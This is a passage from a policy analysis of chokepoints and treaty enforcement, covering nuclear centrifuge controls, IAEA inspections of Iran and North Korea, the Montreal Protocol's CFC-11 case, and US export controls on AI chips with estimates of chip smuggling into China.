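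The number shows that chemists can invent drugs faster than diplomats can ban them. But it is a poor guide to how much people use, because a substance found in a single seizure counts the same as one with a million users. A better indication comes from Asia, where authorities seized record amounts of methamphetamine and ketamine in 2025. CNA's *Asia's synthetic drug seizures hit new highs as scam links 'deepen'* (2026) reports that prices still fell. This suggests that supply was growing faster than seizures.

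It is less clear how far the Taliban's ban pushed opioid users towards synthetics. Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a 'turning point', says UNODC* reports that fentanyls and nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, could replace heroin permanently. According to the professional society ISSUP, reports of new synthetic opioids rose in most regions in 2023 and 2024, particularly in Europe, Oceania and Africa, and UNODC thinks they may be filling part of the gap left by heroin. The timing is consistent with the ban having an effect, but deaths from fentanyl in the United States had been climbing for years before it, so the switch there must have had other causes.

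A substitute that replaces a drug dose for dose can still do a different amount of harm. A market that loses several thousand tonnes of opium and gains a few tonnes of fentanyl is smaller by weight, but it may kill more people, because a small error in mixing a very potent drug can be fatal. A regime that controls a list of named products therefore needs some way to judge what will replace each of them. If the likely substitute is more dangerous, leaving the original uncontrolled may do less damage than controlling it.

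### Making it at home

Once buyers can produce a good themselves, there is no shipment to intercept. Cannabis is close to this point, with people growing it in at least 155 countries, according to UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation*, whereas most illicit poppy grows in three. Nuclear weapons seem to be at the other extreme, and since the 1950s governments have tried to keep them hard to produce by restricting exports of the equipment that makes fissile material.

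Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controlling supply no longer works for gas centrifuges. These machines enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, and they have become the usual route to a weapon. Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, traced the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, drawing on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp's team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

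Kemp found that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. According to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The machine stayed the same while ordinary factories and engineers improved, so a barrier that existed in the 1950s slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. A small secret plant is also very hard to find.

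Kemp concludes from this that institutions built to control technology are no longer adequate, and that governments must return to working on motives. If a state wants the bomb because it feels threatened, others should reduce the threat; if it wants prestige, they should make the bomb shameful, as they have done with chemical and biological weapons. Kemp notes that most countries able to build centrifuges, among them Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon, and suggests that they valued good relations with the United States and its allies more than a bomb.

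That last observation is strong evidence that motives matter. The claim about technology is harder to assess, because the sample may over-represent states that succeeded. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes Kemp's cases as the twenty states that have built enrichment facilities, thirteen of them without outside help. Such a list would omit states that gave up early, or never began because the task looked too hard, and these are the states that controls are most likely to have stopped.

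### What controls on nuclear technology still achieve

Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees with Kemp but stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish controls. Controls force a state to develop its own centrifuge and spend time on problems that a supplier would already have solved. They can also keep it from building high-performance models. These controls now delay states, but it is an open question by how much.

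Home production may be very difficult for many states. *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (Hymans 2012) points out that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun after 1970 failed outright, and most of the others took far longer than planned. Nuclear hardware and knowledge were spreading during this period, so neither can have been the main thing the failed projects lacked. Hymans blames rulers in many developing countries, who undermined the professionalism of their own scientists and engineers and so wrecked the projects they were trying to speed up. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of the book, similarly concludes that how a state organises its programme will probably decide whether it gets the bomb.

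Export controls and bad management probably work together to stop such projects, even though bad management alone might seem enough to explain these failures. Export controls can force a state to develop a plant instead of buying a working one and simply running it. Development requires managing years of research, which badly run governments are especially bad at. Kemp concedes part of this, telling MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions and that technological barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

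The customers of Abdul Qadeer Khan show how much some states depended on outside help. According to The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021), Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch company and used them in Pakistan's programme. He later ran a network that sold equipment and assistance to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya placed the largest order, for a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes how the network had to buy or make about a million parts to fill that order and took over a factory in Malaysia.

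Kemp's critics and supporters can both cite this history. If home production were as easy as Kemp suggests, it is odd that three governments paid a smuggler for help, though they may have found buying quicker. Yet the network evaded the controls long enough that Iran and Libya, both under IAEA inspection, nearly acquired production-scale plants before other governments found out, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute also warns that the designs and know-how survived the network's collapse, so Iran and North Korea might now need little further help.

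David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear smuggling, argued at a Carnegie Endowment event (2010) that networks as extensive as Khan's are rare because they are difficult to organise. Khan also had unusual advantages, including access to a national programme's suppliers and, for the transfers to North Korea, some backing from senior Pakistani officials.

Kemp is probably right that controls cannot keep the centrifuge from a determined and competent industrial state. Other governments can only try to change such a state's motives or use inspections and sanctions. Controls are more useful against governments with weak industry and poor management, some of which are also the hardest to persuade. Kemp names North Korea and Iran as the difficult cases for a policy based on motives, and both were Khan's customers. Abandoning controls in favour of persuasion would therefore remove an obstacle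 where persuasion is least likely to succeed.

### What makes a chokepoint last

A chokepoint works only until the quickest way around it is ready. Suppose a new foreign supplier would need fifteen years to get started, home production would take twenty, and a substitute could be ready in eight. The controls would then work for about eight years, and making home production harder would not extend that. For AI chips, the possible ways around the controls include a Chinese chip industry and methods of training models with less computing power.

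Supply is easier to control when there are few suppliers, but the number of producing countries is a misleading measure of this. Almost all coca grows in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, yet output is at a record high because each country has a great many growers and no government fully controls them. The League of Nations had far more success controlling legal heroin, which came from a small number of companies that could be located and had reputations to protect.

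A chokepoint is also more secure if production depends on tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. One employee carried centrifuge designs out of a Dutch firm, but copying a design is much quicker than assembling a team that can make it work. The protection weakens as experienced people change jobs or train others, and it disappears if someone builds the skill into a machine or writes instructions that a beginner can follow.

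Containment depends as much on the lack of a substitute as on the difficulty of the controlled process. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, recounts that an American programme to enrich uranium with lasers ran for 27 years and spent more than $2 billion before its owner gave up in 1999. A ban on that technology would have been easy to enforce but almost useless, because centrifuges enriched uranium more cheaply. Similarly, perfect control of poppy fields would not end opioid addiction now that fentanyl exists.

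Even a process with no substitute becomes easier as general industrial ability spreads. Kemp's centrifuge was good enough for a bomb in 1965 and still is today, and every improvement in ordinary manufacturing makes it easier to build. When a technology keeps advancing, by contrast, its leading producers may stay ahead for decades, and controls can keep others a few years behind. But that lead gives lasting protection only if older versions cannot do the harm.

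Finally, production has to be visible to someone who can stop it. Poppy fields are easy to see from above, which helped the Taliban clear the south, but in Badakhshan knowing where the fields were did not make farmers give them up. Staying hidden also limits how much violators can produce. Plots that fit inside a walled compound yield little opium. A centrifuge plant small enough to hide takes longer to make material for a bomb, while one as large as Libya ordered needs a million parts from suppliers who may reveal it.

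## Detecting and punishing violations by states

Kemp thinks most governments could build a centrifuge plant small enough to hide, but they would also have to hide it from inspectors. Under arms control treaties, detecting and punishing a violation takes five steps. A government declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration. If they find a discrepancy, their organisation decides whether the government has broken its obligations. The organisation can then refer the case to a political body, usually the UN Security Council, which decides on a penalty. A violator can escape punishment if any step fails, and each has failed at least once.

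### Declarations and inspections

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and found it all there. Other buildings at the centre housed part of a secret weapons programme. Iraq was also building a plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had dropped soon after the Second World War. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it had little information about where to look. Other governments learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with the magnets.

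The IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to report more of their activities and to let inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice and take samples that can reveal traces of uranium years later. The protocol is voluntary, and a state can stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then greatly expanded its own germ weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible because livestock do catch anthrax. President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Two years later, Meselson and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of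 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains that the chemical weapons treaty has monitoring and the biological weapons treaty doesn't because governments thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield. Trager also argues that both treaties matter despite violations. Only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on them could not admit it to colleagues. Such secrecy hampers a weapons programme, but Trager's first argument weakens the second. If powerful states gave up biological weapons because they saw little use for them, many would have done so without a treaty.

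### From suspicion to a finding

Once inspectors have access, they can be very good at catching a false declaration. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. One isotope in plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was purified. The agency's samples pointed to several operations over several years. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from these operations. North Korea refused, and by April the agency's board had found it in breach.

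The board took much longer over Iran. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the inspectors suspected that Iran had moved nuclear material and equipment to an unknown location in late 2003 and early 2004, and judged its explanations not technically credible. The board passed resolutions demanding cooperation in June 2020, twice in 2022 and twice in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). It did not find Iran in non-compliance until 12 June 2025.

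The delay is partly because 35 governments sit on the board, and they vote on findings as governments rather than judges. The finding itself covered only Iran's failure to cooperate, though the board added that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Neither statement means that inspectors had found a bomb programme. A government that obstructs an investigation can therefore expect years of argument about procedure, which may harm it much less than letting inspectors find the evidence.

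Syria shows how hard it can be to assign blame even after an obvious violation. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Inspectors supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war. But attacks continued, mostly with chlorine, which is legal to own because water companies and factories need it. Sarin also killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. When a joint team from the UN and the chemical weapons organisation blamed the government, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

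The organisation's members, none of whom has a veto, voted in 2018 to let its staff name those responsible for chemical attacks. The staff blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, far more than Assad had declared. Still, a government that had used sarin gave up most of its known stock without a fight. The treaty failed to end chemical attacks in Syria, but it probably limited how many people they killed.

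### Referral, withdrawal and the veto

North Korea responded to the request for special inspections by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which any member may do on three months' notice. The Security Council asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed in 2002 over evidence of a separate uranium enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice, and left. The IAEA referred the case to the Council again the next month. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

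In more than 50 years, only North Korea has left the treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is true as far as anyone knows, but North Korea operated its reactor and separated plutonium while it was a member, then left before it tested a bomb. The treaty gave other governments a warning, but they didn't agree on how to respond.

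Iran's first referral, in 2006, was more effective. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour. These sanctions, and the American and European ones that followed, helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement. The agreement included an unusual way around the veto, known as "snapback". If any of its main parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned, but none could use its veto to stop them.

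The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran protected the return of UN sanctions from a veto, but not the renewal of the expert panel that tracks violations of them. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China denied that this was legal. A year later, a Security Council draft to renew the panel won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia had also vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in 2024.

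The latest referral met the same opposition. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This came fifteen months after the finding and more than six years after the first resolution demanding cooperation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) reports that new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. The Council met on the case in October, but Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

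### Iran: from the 2015 agreement to the war

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to the low levels that power reactors need, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted unusually thorough inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018. Bunn (2026) argues in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* that this freed Iran to produce highly enriched uranium, develop better centrifuges and abandon the extra inspections. Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the withdrawal, then did all three. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

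Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the same day the board passed a resolution critical of Iran.

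The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva, and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran reached an initial deal to end the war. It required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that inspectors hoped to be in Iran soon and would first check whether their seals were intact (Al-Monitor, 2026). By September the two sides were again exchanging strikes.

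The table compares what the agency knew just before the first strikes with what it knew in late 2026. Its main source is the IAEA director general's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| | 12 June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | About 440.9 kg, nearly all of it verified | Amount and location unknown |
| Three operating enrichment plants | Under inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged; no access |
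| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared that day; inspection due on 13 June | Exact location unknown; never inspected |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access |
| Bushehr nuclear power station | Under inspection | Under inspection |

The IAEA considers about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, enough for one bomb. The missing uranium contains about 265 kilograms of it, enough for ten. The agency's rules call for monthly checks on such material, and inspectors had missed about 17 by November 2026. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the uranium survived the 2025 strikes, ThePrint reported in February 2026. Satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of it.

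There is also no sign that Iran has rebuilt its enrichment plants. FDD (2026), from a Washington institute that favours pressure on Iran, found no public evidence of renewed enrichment at Iran's previously declared plants. But this is weak evidence about undeclared plants. The agency's estimate of Iran's centrifuges was already years out of date when the bombing began, and even a fairly small hidden plant could further enrich uranium that is already at 60 per cent.

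Inspectors visited only Bushehr in the three months before the IAEA board's November meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency has become "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Some Iranian politicians want to go further than refusing inspections. *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026) describes an intense debate in Iran's power circles. Ebrahim Azizi, head of parliament's national security committee, said parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the NPT once the leadership decided to (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026).

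The strikes therefore reduced what Iran could do at its known plants and left other governments far less able to tell what it was doing elsewhere. Whether that delays an Iranian bomb depends mainly on what Iran's leaders now want. Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is not an encouraging precedent. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack turned a drifting, uncertain effort into a determined secret programme. Inspectors at Tuwaitha missed that programme.

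### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

Iran says it refuses inspections because of the risk of another attack. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential.

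Such a fear can prevent an agreement even between governments that both want one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to defeat, and that often no level of monitoring does both.

Suppose a state promises to keep no more than ten missiles, and its rival will believe the promise only if inspectors can locate at least eight of them. If knowing where six are would be enough for a successful surprise attack, any inspection good enough to reassure the rival would also tempt it to attack. The state therefore refuses inspections, and both sides go on arming. Now suppose the missiles and both governments' wish for a deal are the same, but an attack would require knowing where nine are. Inspectors could then locate eight, and the agreement could work.

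Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after 1991. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons within a few years but kept obstructing inspectors. Searching palaces and security offices could have proved that the weapons were gone, but it would also have shown how Saddam Hussein's bodyguards worked. Saddam had reason to fear this, because American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, and in 1998 the United States and Britain bombed several of those forces' sites. He also seems to have wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, so fear of attack is probably not the whole explanation. By 2003 Iraq had no convincing way to prove it had disarmed, and the United States invaded.

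Iran fits the argument better after June 2025 than before. It told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant one day before the bombing, and diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that the attackers struck. Israel must have planned the attack long before, so this doesn't show that the agency's information guided it. But an Iranian official deciding whether to reveal the uranium's current location would have to assume that American and Israeli planners might find out. Iran's earlier obstruction is harder to excuse. It was evading questions about undeclared sites by 2019, although it could point to years of sabotage and the killing of its scientists.

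States accept monitoring more readily when it reveals little that an enemy doesn't already know. The American-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites, which each side was already using to count the other's missile silos. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors concentrated on uranium and centrifuges at plants whose locations were public, and had little reason to examine Iran's defenses. Since the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the location of the uranium has become a military secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures", which might help if Iran could show part of its stock without revealing the rest, but they can't remove the threat of attack.

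The same trade-off limits treaties on other weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials said the inspections would not catch cheats but would expose secrets about biodefence and the drug industry.

### Why rivals enforce together

The nuclear regime would never have worked if the great powers had used their vetoes whenever an ally was in trouble. Coe and Vaynman's earlier paper, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), compares the regime to a cartel. Each superpower might have liked a loyal ally to have the bomb, but would have lost more if the other's allies had acquired it too. Both were therefore better off restraining their own allies as long as the other did the same. Companies in a price-fixing cartel make a similar bargain when they agree not to undercut each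 other.

The United States and the Soviet Union both acted against the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, though not consistently. American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union pressed North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and pressure from both helped to stop the test. But the United States tolerated Israel's bomb and, during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, largely overlooked Pakistan's, which China had helped to develop.

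The bargain also explains why early plans failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. In a work reviewed by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

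On this account, enforcement depends more on relations between the great powers than on the wording of treaties. Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2010 and oppose them now. Their view of an Iranian bomb may not have changed, but Iran has since supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine, and the United States is now at war with Iran. By the time the General Assembly debated the veto of the experts' panel, resolutions to end that war had also recently been vetoed in the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Russia and China would find it hard to join the sanctions without appearing to support the attacks on Iran.

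### The nuclear record as containment

With so many failures, the small number of nuclear-armed states needs some explanation. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and a tenth, South Africa, built a few and dismantled them, so the total is still well below Kennedy's forecast. Proliferation has also slowed. Six states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1967, counting Israel, which probably had a bomb by the end of that period, and four have done so in the 59 years since. At the earlier pace, about 22 states would have acquired them by now.

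Using that pace as a baseline favors the treaty, because the states with the strongest motives and the best laboratories built the bomb first, and most of the others might never have tried. Of the four states that acquired the bomb later, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs. Only North Korea acquired the bomb after joining, which could mean that the treaty works or that states that want the bomb don't join.

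Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to separate these explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* States may join because they don't want nuclear weapons, so members could pursue them less often than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to make such commitments, then compared members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join. If membership merely reflected that inclination, the two groups should have been equally likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but members were still less likely to do so.

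This answers the objection well but not completely. A government's willingness to sign treaties on human rights or the environment may reveal little about whether it secretly wants a bomb, and no statistical method can match countries on something nobody has measured. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether the question can be answered at all, and notes that studies have reached different results. As with the drug treaties, so many countries have joined the NPT that hardly any are left for comparison. Comparing members with non-members could also make the treaty look less effective than it is. According to its supporters, one benefit of the treaty is that states know more about what their neighbours are doing, and this may reassure non-members too.

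Sanctions raise a similar selection problem. They have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes already under way, but *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that their main effect is to deter states from starting. The United States made the threat credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring it to cut off aid to states that imported the means to make a bomb. Leaders who depended on American trade or protection could see what they would lose by starting a programme. Only isolated governments with less to lose started programmes, and they were the ones most likely to defy sanctions.

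For example, suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight drop the idea because they fear sanctions, and two go ahead and persist even after sanctions are imposed. The record then shows that sanctions failed both times they were imposed, although the policy stopped eight programmes out of ten. Miller tests the argument on the years 1950 to 2000 and finds that, once the threat of sanctions was credible, states more dependent on the United States were less likely to start a programme. That pattern would be hard to explain if sanctions were useless. But states that depend on the United States often enjoy its military protection as well, so some of them may have had less need for a bomb.

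In inspection-game terms, Miller describes how a penalty affects states that comply, which don't appear in a list of violations. Governments still have to deal with states that break the rules. *The Right Tool* (2021) compares policies towards nuclear programmes between 1945 and 2012, and argues that cooperative offers with lasting commitments are the best way to reverse them. Coercion sometimes works but can also make proliferation worse. The two arguments are compatible, since a threat may prevent a programme that the same threat could not end. However, the next president may not honour an offer. Iran's leaders accepted one in 2015 and lost most of its benefits three years later.

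The nuclear regime has therefore probably reduced the number of states with the bomb, though nobody can say by how many. Its future could depend heavily on Iran. If Iran withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would be only the second state to do so, after North Korea, but its withdrawal could affect its neighbours much more than North Korea's did. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

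### Ozone: an easier problem and a visible violation

Members of the Montreal Protocol have cut production of the main ozone-destroying gases by about 99 per cent. Chemical companies developed affordable substitutes for most uses, so governments didn't have to ask people to give up refrigerators. Developing countries had extra time to comply and have received more than $3 billion from a special fund. The protocol also bans members from trading the controlled gases with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would have lost both suppliers and customers. Eventually every country joined.

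Payments and penalties can also work together. In the mid-1990s Russia admitted that it would miss its Montreal Protocol deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting gases. Other members restricted its exports of the gases and offered money to close its factories, and production ended around 2000. Chayes and Chayes would recommend such funding for a government that lacks the means to comply, though the trade restrictions may have helped by keeping pressure on Russia.

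The protocol's hardest test involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. By 2010 its production was illegal almost everywhere, and countries had reported producing close to none since 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) compared those reports with measurements of the air at remote sites. The gas's concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but the decline then slowed by about half. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink over time, so the best explanation was that someone was making it again.

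Those measurements could detect a violation but not locate it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, where the air often arrives from China. It combined them with wind models and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had sent people to talk to foam manufacturers. Staff at 18 Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

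China increased inspections and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the violation, according to Montzka and colleagues' *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021). Scientists confirmed that the violation had largely ended using the same instruments that had detected it. Some damage remains, because much of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam and will leak out for decades.

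China's government had good reasons to act. The violators were private companies breaking Chinese law to save a little money, and closing them down had almost no effect on the state's security or income. In contrast, North Korea's plutonium and Syria's sarin belonged to the state. The monitoring was also much easier to accept, because the air was sampled in South Korea without anyone having to enter China, and the results would not have helped an air force choose targets.

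Even so, about six years passed between the first illegal emissions and the first published evidence. Rigby and colleagues could attribute only 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China with confidence, because few monitoring stations were close enough to other possible sources. If a factory in a region without such stations had produced the rest, the global average would have shown the emissions but not their source.

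## Export controls on AI chips

Smuggled AI chips leave nothing in the air for a distant monitoring station to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that selling them inside China is not a crime. Beijing therefore has much less reason to stop the trade than it had to stop illegal foam-making. The United States has to stop the chips before they reach China, often in countries where American investigators have no powers of their own.

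### The chokepoints

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips that other companies can buy. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. Its factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make almost all of this memory.

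Most of these firms are outside the United States, but under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. It also presses the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own controls.

Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips. Nvidia's chips are small, valuable and made by the million, so a smuggler can move a useful number in a few crates. The most advanced lithography machine is the size of a bus, and a chip factory would struggle to keep a stolen one running without engineers from ASML, its maker. ASML still sells older machines to China, and expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

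### New rules and new chips

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast processing with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling them. The table shows what followed. The purchase figures come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to count every chip that Chinese companies own or rent.

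| Date | Change in the rules | Legal Chinese purchases under them (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No general limit on AI chips | 63,000, nearly all Nvidia A100s |
| October 2022 | Licences for the A100, H100 and similar chips | 155,000, as A800s and H800s with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits on processing power | 245,000, mostly as H20s |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Few |
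| July 2025 | United States lifts the H20 restriction, then China restricts imports | Few |
| By February 2026 | United States allows some H200 sales, case by case | Orders unconfirmed when ChinaTalk counted |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for exports to five more countries | Not yet known |

By these figures, Chinese companies bought about 86 per cent of their legal foreign compute after the controls began. For a year they could buy the H800, which processes data as fast as the H100, the chip the rule was meant to block. The 2023 revision was much stricter. An H20 has only about 15 per cent of the processing power of an H200, so it took nearly 1.5 million H20s to provide 224,000 H100-equivalents. But Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of memory bandwidth, and according to ChinaTalk it may be better than an H100 at running a trained model. H100-equivalents are based on processing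 speed, so they understate the H20's value for that purpose.

The H200 decision reversed policy by letting China buy a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power. So far it has had less effect than one might expect. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

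### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the top of the interval, smuggling would have supplied more than half of China's compute.

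The estimate combines two methods because smugglers have to remove a chip from the legal supply chain and then sell it. Epoch calls these steps diversion and resale.

To estimate how many chips were diverted to China, Epoch listed every alleged case from 2024 and 2025 that it could find in indictments and press investigations. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The increase has a far larger effect on the estimate.

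| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 188,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

This simple division comes close to Epoch's result for diversion, which has a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25 per cent, with an interval of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

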